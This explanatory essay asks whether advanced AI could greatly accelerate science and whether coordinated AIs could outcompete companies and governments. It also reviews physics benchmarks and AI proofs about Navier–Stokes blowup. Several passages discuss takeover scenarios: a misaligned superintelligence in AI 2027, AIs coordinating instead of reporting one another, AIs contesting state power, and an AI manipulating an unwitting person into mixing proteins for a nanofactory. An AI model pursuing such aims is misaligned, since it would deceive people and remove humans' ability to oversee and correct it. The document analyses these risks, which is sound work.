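# Could advanced AI accelerate physics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and could coordinated AIs outcompete human institutions?

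## What is being claimed about AI, science and groups of AIs?

Much of the writing on catastrophic risk includes two forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that very capable AI would compress decades of progress in physics, bioengineering and nanotechnology into a few years. The second is that many general-purpose AI systems working as one organisation would outperform human-run companies, research fields and governments.

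The two claims are linked because both concern how much power AIs could have in the physical world. AI runs on computers that people build, supply with electricity and can switch off. Today it acts on the world through people, or through machines that people own and maintain. New technology, such as factories that need no staff or weapons that existing defences cannot stop, could reduce that dependence. The technology would give AIs less power if they worked at cross purposes or reported one another to the authorities. Coordination would let them build it, keep control of it and use it for a shared goal.

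In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn of dangers in such a period, including a takeover by AI systems or by the people who control them, and new means of destruction such as bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology. They think the same acceleration could also bring much longer healthy lives and great material abundance. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and Alexander, presents a similar argument as a fictional timeline. A company called OpenBrain hands most of its research to AI by mid-2027, its progress speeds up tenfold, and the year ends with a superintelligence that does not share its makers' goals. Stories of this kind also require that the AIs, or the people directing them, want something that others would resist, and neither forecast supplies that premise.

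### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now do long stretches of skilled work without help. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model's success rate drops to half. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives that length as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. Models released since then often finish software jobs that would take a person a day or more. Clark also reports that, on the third day of one run, a startup's system proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and a proof-checking program accepted every step. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists other results. AI has proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite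 time when an outside force drives the fluid. It has written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The report also identifies continuing weaknesses in learning after training, very long tasks and robust planning. Nearly all the results it lists came from work done on computers, which didn't require building instruments or waiting for cells to grow.

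### AGI, superintelligence and the routes between them

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that work on a shared task and exchange information.

Writers on the subject often leave the larger terms vague. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) more concretely than most, as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. That is a lower bar than the name may suggest, since the median person could not design a vaccine or a particle detector. But today's models already surpass people in many respects, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

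They set a far higher standard for superintelligence, which must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They compare it with a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence would have to beat it reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. If the group numbered 20,000, the system would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of expert work within a single year. They limit the group to 2010 technology because people with newer tools could, in principle, first build a superintelligence and then let it do the task.

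This definition already implies that a superintelligence would outperform a corporation at cognitive work. The open question is whether many AGIs, each no more capable than a typical person at most things, could reach that level by working together. The definition also assumes an ideal group, better coordinated than most real companies or ministries, so AIs might overtake actual institutions some time before they qualified as a superintelligence.

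Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could run in parallel and reinforce one another:

- Scaling: developers go on enlarging models, training data and computing power, as they have for the past decade.
- Paradigm shifts: researchers find methods that depart sharply from the present way of building AI.
- Group agents: many AGIs combine into a larger whole, such as a fully automated corporation, that can solve problems beyond any single member.
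- Recursive improvement: AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds up the research again.

The forecast about organisations depends most on group agents, a subject on which the forecasters admit to large gaps in knowledge. Bigger groups need more coordination, and nobody yet knows how fast the time, effort and error involved in keeping members working together would rise in a group made of AIs. AIs have some advantages over human staff, the main one being that a developer can copy a trained system, including its memories, as often as the hardware allows. Developers are planning for very large numbers of AIs. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes OpenAI's public roadmap, which calls for hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" and, a little over a year later, a fully automated research workforce.

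Even a superintelligence in this demanding sense would face limits. Experiments that no one can simulate accurately have to run in real time, and making things takes time, energy and materials however good the design is. Genewein and colleagues explicitly avoid treating nanobot swarms or a cure for ageing as certain to follow. The forecast about science therefore needs a separate argument about particular fields and what holds them back.

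### How much faster would science go?

People who say that AI will accelerate science may mean any of three things, and the differences between them are large.

The modest claim is that AI helps researchers by writing code, searching the literature, suggesting hypotheses and sometimes proving theorems. This is already true, as the record of 2026 shows. It implies little about the pace of a whole field, because a field can move only as fast as its bottleneck, the slowest necessary step. A biologist who plans an experiment in an hour instead of a week may still wait three months for the animals.

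A bolder version holds that AI speeds up an entire field severalfold, so that ten years' worth of results arrive in two or three. This could well be true of one subject but not of a closely related one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that can advance mostly through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in high-energy particle physics and drug development. On this view, the gains within physics and bioengineering could be large or small depending on the area.

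The strongest claim is that AI would deliver a century of progress across all of technology in a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend this claim, calling a century of technological development in less than a decade likely. They argue that the supply of AI research labour (the thinking work in research) is growing hundreds of times faster than the human supply. To convey the scale, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. Around 200 days would then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would come less than four years before the first footprints on the Moon.

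Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting at METR, goes further. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra said there is a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the age of hunter-gatherers. That would be 10,000 years of progress in 25 years. Cotra added that most economists would expect a slightly larger population and somewhat better technology. The 10,000 years are hard to convert into a rate of progress because there was very little technical change during most of them, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse mean a century of progress at the recent pace.

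The average rate of progress across all technology may be the wrong thing to measure when assessing catastrophic risk. A single dangerous invention could matter more than a general acceleration, and it could arrive early in a decade of slow progress or fail to arrive in a fast one.

### What would "hard to beat" mean?

The forecast about organisations is just as elastic, because companies, research fields and governments compete for different things.

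An organisation of AIs is hard to beat in a market if it sells better or cheaper products than its human rivals can. The automated corporation that Genewein and colleagues imagine would win this way, but it would still operate under rules that others enforce. Shareholders could replace its management, a court could freeze its accounts, and a regulator could withdraw its licence, so commercial success alone would not put it beyond human control.

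AIs would be hard to beat in a research field if they reached the important results first and produced too many for people to keep up with. Clark, who has a stake in the matter as a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this has begun. He defines "the singularity" as the period when science and technology advance faster than humans can make sense of them, and he presents the quantum-computing proof as an early example. Mathematicians who fall behind may lose only the credit for being first, but falling behind would have more serious consequences in a field that produces weapons or medicines.

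A contest for power raises questions that don't come up when a team of agents competes to write software. The AIs' opponents would be governments with police, armies and the ability to cut off electricity, and to prevail the AIs would eventually have to manage without human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debate when AI might become "self-sufficient", meaning that it could keep increasing its own numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks this is close, while Lee thinks it may never happen. They discuss how capable humanoid robots are, whether anyone would profit from building self-sufficient systems, and how much of industry depends on tacit knowledge, which is what workers know but have never written down.

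A strong result in one of these arenas is therefore weak evidence about the others. But success in one could lead to success in another. Revenue from a market could pay for robots and data centres, and a lead in research could produce the technology that decides a struggle for power. Arguments about catastrophe usually depend on a sequence like this, and they need a good explanation of each step to be convincing.

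### Where the two claims come from

The starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Its best-known passage, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He expected it to consist of vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess, but he also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, which did not happen. He compared the machine with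 a single brilliant person, a far lower bar than the tens of thousands of experts in the DeepMind definition.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of complex products by machines that place atoms or molecules one by one. The book also contains an early form of the claim about organisations. It describes corporations, armies and research laboratories as a sort of artificial intelligence system, able to solve problems that their members cannot, and governments as sluggish and befuddled "yet superhuman in their sheer capability". Drexler reasoned that if automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, one year of their work would equal a million years of engineering. This calculation counts only thinking time and leaves out the time it takes to make and test things. He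 wanted to use those million years to design protection against dangerous self-copying machines. He also expected people to use AI systems to check and balance one another, which is the opposite of what the catastrophe argument assumes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity, made nanotechnology part of that argument. He uses it as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He argues that physical analysis has already shown that molecular machines could do enough to overwhelm humanity. A superintelligence could use them or find a better method, so in his view finding flaws in a particular scenario does not remove the danger. In his usual illustration, an AI orders custom proteins over the internet and gets an unwitting person to mix them, and the mixture forms a crude first nanofactory. He does not think a pandemic could replace this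 step, because an AI would need its own manufacturing before it could do without the people who keep its computers running. The lower bound is only as reliable as the physical analysis behind it, and it concerns what is possible, not how many years of laboratory work would be needed first.

Cotra predicts that a vast population of superhuman agents would invent technologies, and more powerful successors, much faster than people could. "A year or two into this process", this AI civilisation would probably have molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes this prediction in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) and splits the reasoning into two claims. The first is that AIs would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible on the evidence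 so far. The second is that enough such AIs could then build the technologies within a couple of years, which assumes that a shortage of excellent workers is the main obstacle. Hardly anyone has examined the second claim by estimating how long a given number of AIs, working at a given speed, would take to build a specific technology.

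## How much would a large supply of AI researchers speed up science?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of progress in less than a decade. They start by estimating that human research effort grows about 4% a year worldwide, while the research effort of AI systems grows about 25-fold a year. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share, but once AI contributes about as much as people do, the total begins to grow at close to the AI rate. If more research labour brings faster progress, science then speeds up abruptly.

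The forecast measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. This covers only work that a person can do at a computer, so the forecast depends on how quickly this kind of labour is growing and how heavily progress relies on it.

### How fast the supply is growing

The 25-fold figure combines two trends. The hardware available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of work the same hardware can do at a fixed level of ability grows about tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse base the tenfold estimate largely on prices. In late 2022 the model GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. If developers could run 100,000 AIs with the skill of expert researchers, at this pace the number would pass ten million,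 roughly the number of human researchers in the world, in about 17 months.

In the Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues use a similar method but get a lower figure. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar improves 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Over ten years, that would be a ten-billion-fold increase. The two estimates differ mostly in their figures for efficiency. Genewein and colleagues point out that competition between companies also lowers prices, so a tenfold drop in price may overstate the technical gain.

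They also calculate that if spending on hardware stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. On these assumptions, a hobbyist could afford the computing behind this year's most expensive AI results by 2036. But the calculation covers only work that AI can already do. More capable models may need far more computing power, and developers may use much of the new supply for AI research instead of serving users.

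MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the trends past the point where AI matches human research effort, which they think fairly likely within a decade or two. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and other trends have slowed, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year. Their aggressive scenario keeps the 25-fold rate, helped by a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. They put the chance of such a loop at roughly even. Over ten years the aggressive rate gives a hundred-trillion-fold increase and the conservative rate gives about ten million. (At one point they describe the conservative increase as ten billion-fold, but fivefold growth for ten years comes to ten million, the number in their own table.)

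### Why more researchers need not mean more progress

Economists relate research labour to progress with an idea-production equation. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this form:

g = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.
- g is the yearly growth rate of A.
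- R is research labour.
- α (alpha) is a constant that fits the equation to the data.
- λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work. At 1 there is no loss, and lower values mean that extra researchers add less and less.
- β (beta) reflects how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. At 0, ideas stay as easy to find as ever.

The best-known evidence on β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divided the growth rate of American productivity by the effective number of researchers, calculated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Since the 1930s the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold while growth had stayed level or declined, so growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country must double its effective number of researchers every 13 years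 to keep growth steady.

They found the same pattern in narrower fields. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. In cancer medicine, the years of life saved per clinical trial fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But that figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field can become easier before it becomes harder.

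Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the whole economy in their 2017 working paper. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the estimate from the final version, published in 2020, as 3.1. Both figures assume that researchers never duplicate work. With λ at 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse adopt, the estimate of β drops to 2.4, because duplication then explains part of the decline in research productivity. Even at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level makes the same research workforce about five times less effective at raising it by a further percentage point. Estimates for particular fields range from 0.2 for computer chips to between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields, so the same increase in AI labour could transform one field and barely affect another.

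MacAskill and Moorhouse use the equation to calculate how much research labour it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. With λ at 0.75, multiplying research labour by 100 makes progress only about 30 times faster, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 21.5 times as much labour. Ideas would then also become harder to find ten times faster. To offset that, research labour has to grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%, which makes it 29 times larger after ten years. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a required increase of about 620-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, research labour grows ten million-fold, which they calculate would produce more than three hundred years of progress.

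That margin is large enough to allow for substantial errors in λ and β. The value of λ for AI is especially uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers to a decline in average ability as the profession expands. Adding copies of a good AI model would not reduce average ability in this way, so λ could be closer to 1. But copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ.

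### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of new ideas from growth in output, assuming that a given number of new ideas always produces the same growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by linking American patents to census records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

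Patents per dollar of research spending rose over the period, as did "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Fort and colleagues also found that a 10% increase in a given firm's research spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the 2010s. Patents remained as closely tied to a firm's growth as before, but the growth that patents did not explain weakened.

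Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that markets are spreading good inventions slowly because productive firms no longer take customers from less productive rivals as readily as they once did. The causes are unclear but may include regulation, the market power of established firms and poor access to finance.

If Fort and colleagues are right, a large supply of AI researchers would find new ideas more easily than Bloom's figures imply, but would have more trouble putting them to use. Patents are an imperfect measure, as they acknowledge, because many important ideas are never patented, and those may be the ones getting scarcer. Their results also allow for diminishing returns to research spending, since even at the higher recent rate, a firm that doubled its spending would expect only about 40% more patents.

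The distinction between finding ideas and selling them matters a good deal for catastrophic risk, because an organisation that wants a new weapon for its own use doesn't need customers, whereas an inventor selling a new seed has to persuade thousands of farmers to plant it.

### The work that thinking cannot shorten

The idea-production equation treats research labour as a single quantity, but a research project also includes building apparatus, growing cells and waiting for results. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the effect of speeding up only one part of a job:

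S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the speed-up of the whole project, p is the share of its original time spent on thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes.

A ten-month project might be half thinking and half laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, it takes a day and a half instead of five months, but the laboratory work still takes five months, so the whole project runs 1.98 times faster. If thinking takes up nine of the ten months, the same AI cuts the project to a little over a month, a speed-up of 9.2 times.

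| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The last column shows the maximum speedup, however capable or numerous the AIs are. Faster thinking alone can't make a project run ten times faster unless thinking originally took at least 90% of the time. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies this reasoning field by field and guesses that thinking makes up about 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, where AI could therefore deliver roughly a decade of progress in a year. Nobody has measured p carefully across the sciences, and it differs between projects even within one laboratory.

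A high p does not guarantee a speed-up either. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes clear changes in the pace of discovery in mathematics and software security, but none yet in algorithmic optimisation, the search for faster ways to do a given computation. METR finds the lack of a wider acceleration there puzzling, because this work is also done entirely on computers and researchers have reported impressive results with AI.

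### How AI could reduce the waiting

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow research, but doubt that the delay will be enough to prevent a century of progress in a decade. Their arguments bear on Amdahl's formula in different ways.

One is that AI would choose experiments better. If laboratory time were scarce and thinking abundant, it would make sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the most informative experiments and analysing their results. This does change p. Suppose that better planning let the ten-month project skip half of its laboratory work. Thinking would then make up two thirds of the rest, and with 100-fold faster thinking the project would finish in about two and a half months, almost four times faster than the original. The benefit is largest where existing theory and data narrow down the answer. In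 a poorly understood field, researchers often have to do an experiment to learn that it was unnecessary.

Simulation changes p more directly, by moving work from the laboratory to the computer. If software could do four of the project's five months of laboratory work, p would rise from 50% to 90% and the possible speed-up from two times to nine times. MacAskill and Moorhouse think simulation could often replace physical experiments in synthetic biology, materials science, robotics and other fields. Their best example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. They estimate that experimenters working at their current rate would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. They add that experiments still reveal details that AlphaFold leaves out, some of which matter for drugs. AlphaFold also learned from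 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, and many fields don't have a comparable store of data.

Running many projects at once does not change p. A hundred ten-month projects that start together still take ten months, though they produce a hundred results instead of one. This helps a great deal when the questions are independent, as when chemists screen thousands of candidate materials, but it does little for a chain of experiments in which each depends on the previous result. Within a single project, running experiments in parallel can raise p. If a team has been running its experiments one after another only because it owns one machine, ten machines would shorten the laboratory stage. Both kinds of parallel work require extra machines and labor to operate them. Robots could do part of that labor, and faster equipment would also shorten the laboratory stage.

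MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall technological progress depends on the average field, not the slowest one, so the fields that depend least on experiments could deliver a century's worth of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics made none. They acknowledge in a footnote that the calculation is more complicated, because a field whose products become very cheap can shrink as a share of the economy and count for less. Rapid progress in mathematics also will not bring a vaccine any sooner if the vaccine needs a slow trial.

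They also state the problem mathematically. If AI researchers first take on the work that is easiest to divide among them, each additional researcher finds less work that can proceed without waiting for an experiment. Progress might then rise with the logarithm of research labour, which grows very slowly, so ten million times as much labour would raise the growth rate only about 13-fold. That still exceeds the tenfold increase they need, but it leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Once they allow for that, they write, the case "no longer seems clear". This is a large concession, because a single change in the shape of the equation eliminates a margin that had looked enormous.

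### Can more thinking make up for scarce equipment?

MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with many economists largely about how well thinking can replace equipment. If a chemist with one instrument can get the same results as a chemist with ten by thinking harder, a shortage of instruments matters little. If not, extra chemists will have to wait to use the instrument.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace equipment. A value of zero means labour and equipment are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. At 1, adding labour can always raise output even if the amount of equipment is fixed, but each further increase takes more labour. Below 1, a fixed amount of equipment puts a ceiling on output, however much labour is added.

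MacAskill and Moorhouse add physical inputs to their equation in a form that sets the elasticity at exactly 1. They give thinking a weight of 70%, roughly labour's share of American research spending. With physical inputs fixed, an immediate tenfold speed-up then takes about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times. They round this adjustment up generously and assume that a century of progress in a decade would need 10,000 times as much AI research effort, which is still a thousandth of what their conservative scenario provides.

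Evidence from past research suggests a lower elasticity. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated it at 0.7 to 0.8 using American patent applications and research inputs between 1968 and 2019. They conclude that research equipment is essential to producing ideas. In their view, this equipment has become scarce, but ideas have not become harder to find.

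The difference between an elasticity of 1 and one of 0.75 changes the forecast. If AI thinking became unlimited while all equipment and physical labour stayed fixed, the elasticities that Growiec and colleagues found, combined with MacAskill and Moorhouse's other numbers, imply that effective research input could rise at most about 17-fold at the low end of the range and about 120-fold at the high end. A decade would then bring very roughly 40 to 80 years of progress at the usual pace, which is less than a century's worth but still faster than anything in modern history.

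This ceiling is only a rough guide. Growiec and colleagues studied a period in which people did nearly all the thinking, and a millionfold increase in research labour lies far outside their data. Equipment also wouldn't stay fixed, because scarce instruments would be extremely valuable and investors would rush to build more. Each doubling of both equipment and physical labour would double the ceiling. So if the elasticity is below 1, the pace of science after AGI would depend much more on how quickly people and machines could build laboratories than on how many AIs were available to think.

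### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to inferring AI's effects from its abilities. Their alternative, which they call "AI as Normal Technology," treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities advance quickly, because a long series of steps separates an ability from its consequences.

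Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. The last is often the slowest, because it requires many people to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the problems this causes.

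Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to self-improving AI. Many of the limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This contradicts the DeepMind report, which treats recursive improvement as a possible route to superintelligence. Because these limits are external, a new breakthrough in AI ability is also weak evidence against their view, as they say. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that AI can reach the first stage very quickly in some fields, which they never denied.

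*Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) discusses a "production-progress paradox", in which the output of papers soars while real progress does not. Universities reward researchers for publishing a lot, and AI makes publishing easier. It also lets researchers use methods they don't fully understand, which adds errors that others must find. If human attention is the bottleneck, many more AI-written papers could make it worse. AI reviewers might relieve some of the pressure. This would be easiest in mathematics, where software can check a proof line by line, and harder in medicine, where no comparable program can confirm that a drug works.

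The normal-technology argument is most convincing for inventions that need the cooperation of a whole society. A new medicine has to pass trials, win approval and be adopted by doctors, and more AI researchers would shorten only some of those steps. The argument is weaker for an invention that a small group could build and use on its own, because most of the slow stages involve adoption by other people. Such a group wouldn't need to wait for committees or persuade customers, but it would still need materials, equipment and enough tests to know that the invention worked as designed.

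## What has AI done for physics, and what still limits it?

Faster thinking can help some areas of physics more than others, because a theorist may need only a computer, while a particle physicist may wait twenty years for a machine. AI has helped calculate what known theories imply, predict how physical systems will behave, and design experiments. The evidence is strongest for calculation.

### Calculation

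*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from physicists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists from neighbouring specialties considerably longer. One problem is to find the width of the disturbances that first develop just above a flat plate as fluid flows over it. An agent has to set up a three-dimensional simulation, run it and measure the result. Where a problem called for a formula, Chandra and colleagues supplied numbers to put into it, so that a program could check the answer and nobody could guess it.

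The agents could search the web and run code but received no hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and two models that anyone can download got 27 and 21. Without web search, Astra and Opus still got 46 each, which suggests that they have memorised much of the physics literature. Astra's 49 correct answers include several that seemed wrong at first. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra's answers matched every corrected version.

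No agent solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. This problem is closer than the others to inferring a law from measurements, but it also involves some wordplay, so the agents' failure is limited evidence of a general weakness.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on the full set of problems and graded only the final answers. They call the problems "turn-the-crank" research. Many contributors wrote theirs by changing the conditions of a calculation from one of their own recent papers, as a supervisor might do to give a new graduate student practice.

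Other tests gave AI much lower marks in physics, but many of those marks were wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six widely used sets of questions. One grading program marked the answer P/(3√6) wrong because the official solution was √6P/18, which is equal to it. After the reviewers repaired or removed faulty questions and corrected the grading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of research-level challenges rose from 32% to 87.5%. For four of the six sets, the reviewers examined only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt, so they were unlikely to find wrong answers that it had accepted. The corrected scores may therefore be somewhat too high, but that could hardly explain such a large rise.

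A model can reach a correct final answer through poor reasoning. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked models' solutions part by part. The problems altered the assumptions of a published theory, and the models had to work out what would follow. Without access to outside material, five models solved between 19% and 74% of the problems. With tools, four of the five solved more, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument.

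Chandra and colleagues say that AI agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They point out that research reaches a calculation with a checkable answer only after someone has built a theory, asked a worthwhile question about it and turned that question into something a person or a computer can calculate. If the problem proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is equally interesting. In their experience, current agents are poor at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that people find dull. They acknowledge that they cannot quantify these impressions and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

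### Proofs about fluids and quantum computers

The most famous AI results connected with physics are mathematical proofs. One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and forecasters use to describe moving fluids. For a fluid of constant density that nobody can compress, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν (nu) its viscosity, or internal friction, and f any outside force, such as gravity. The left side of the main equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event they call a singularity or "blowup". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute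 offered a million dollars for the answer.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that starts at rest. A smooth outside force creates a vortex that spirals inward, becoming narrower and faster. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the radius of the vortex core shrinks in proportion to τ^(1/2), and its top speed grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ^(1/2). When the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower and its fluid moves slightly more than ten times faster. The core's volume shrinks so quickly that its energy falls towards zero even as its speed grows without limit.

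Any flow can satisfy the equations if the outside force can be chosen to make up the difference. The difficulty was finding a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth. A simple vortex that blows up would require an infinite force in the ring around its core. OpenAI's construction adds a series of ripples to the ring, and their motion carries momentum to where it is required, so the outside force can stay smooth.

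According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a proof-checking language. People chose the problem, divided the agents into groups and passed useful ideas between them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. It also traces the strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years studying singularities that depend on an outside force.

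Many specialists cared more about a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported a proof by three mathematicians that OpenAI's method works only with a highly contrived force and could never be extended to a fluid without one. One mathematician told Howlett that the most important problem was still unsolved. About two months later, on November 20, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used AI heavily to prove blowup with no outside force. Their method differed from OpenAI's. They used a computer to find a flow that nearly blows up, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Lean has checked this proof too.

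Neither proof means that water can move infinitely fast. The equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the equations stop being accurate long before a vortex shrinks to a point. Engineers already used the equations as an approximation. For *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac asked the head of a company that specialises in turbulence how the first proof would affect engineering, and was told "not much". The methods may eventually improve computer simulations, but none of the engineers Kovac interviewed could say how or when.

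A startup's AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. The best-known quantum methods exploit a hidden pattern in their input. Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers, for instance, finds a repeating sequence. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could also have an exponential advantage on random input, which almost never contains such a pattern.

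They turned this into a question about polynomials. If a quantum computer looks at its input T times before answering yes or no, its probability of saying yes is a polynomial in the input's bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture says that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, illustrates this with:

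f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Each x is 0 or 1, and a bit's influence is the average squared change in f when that bit flips. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, putting its value into the polynomial, and repeating until the remaining polynomial is almost constant. By the theorem, this takes at most a fixed power of T looks for nearly all inputs. So on yes-or-no questions about random input, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one.

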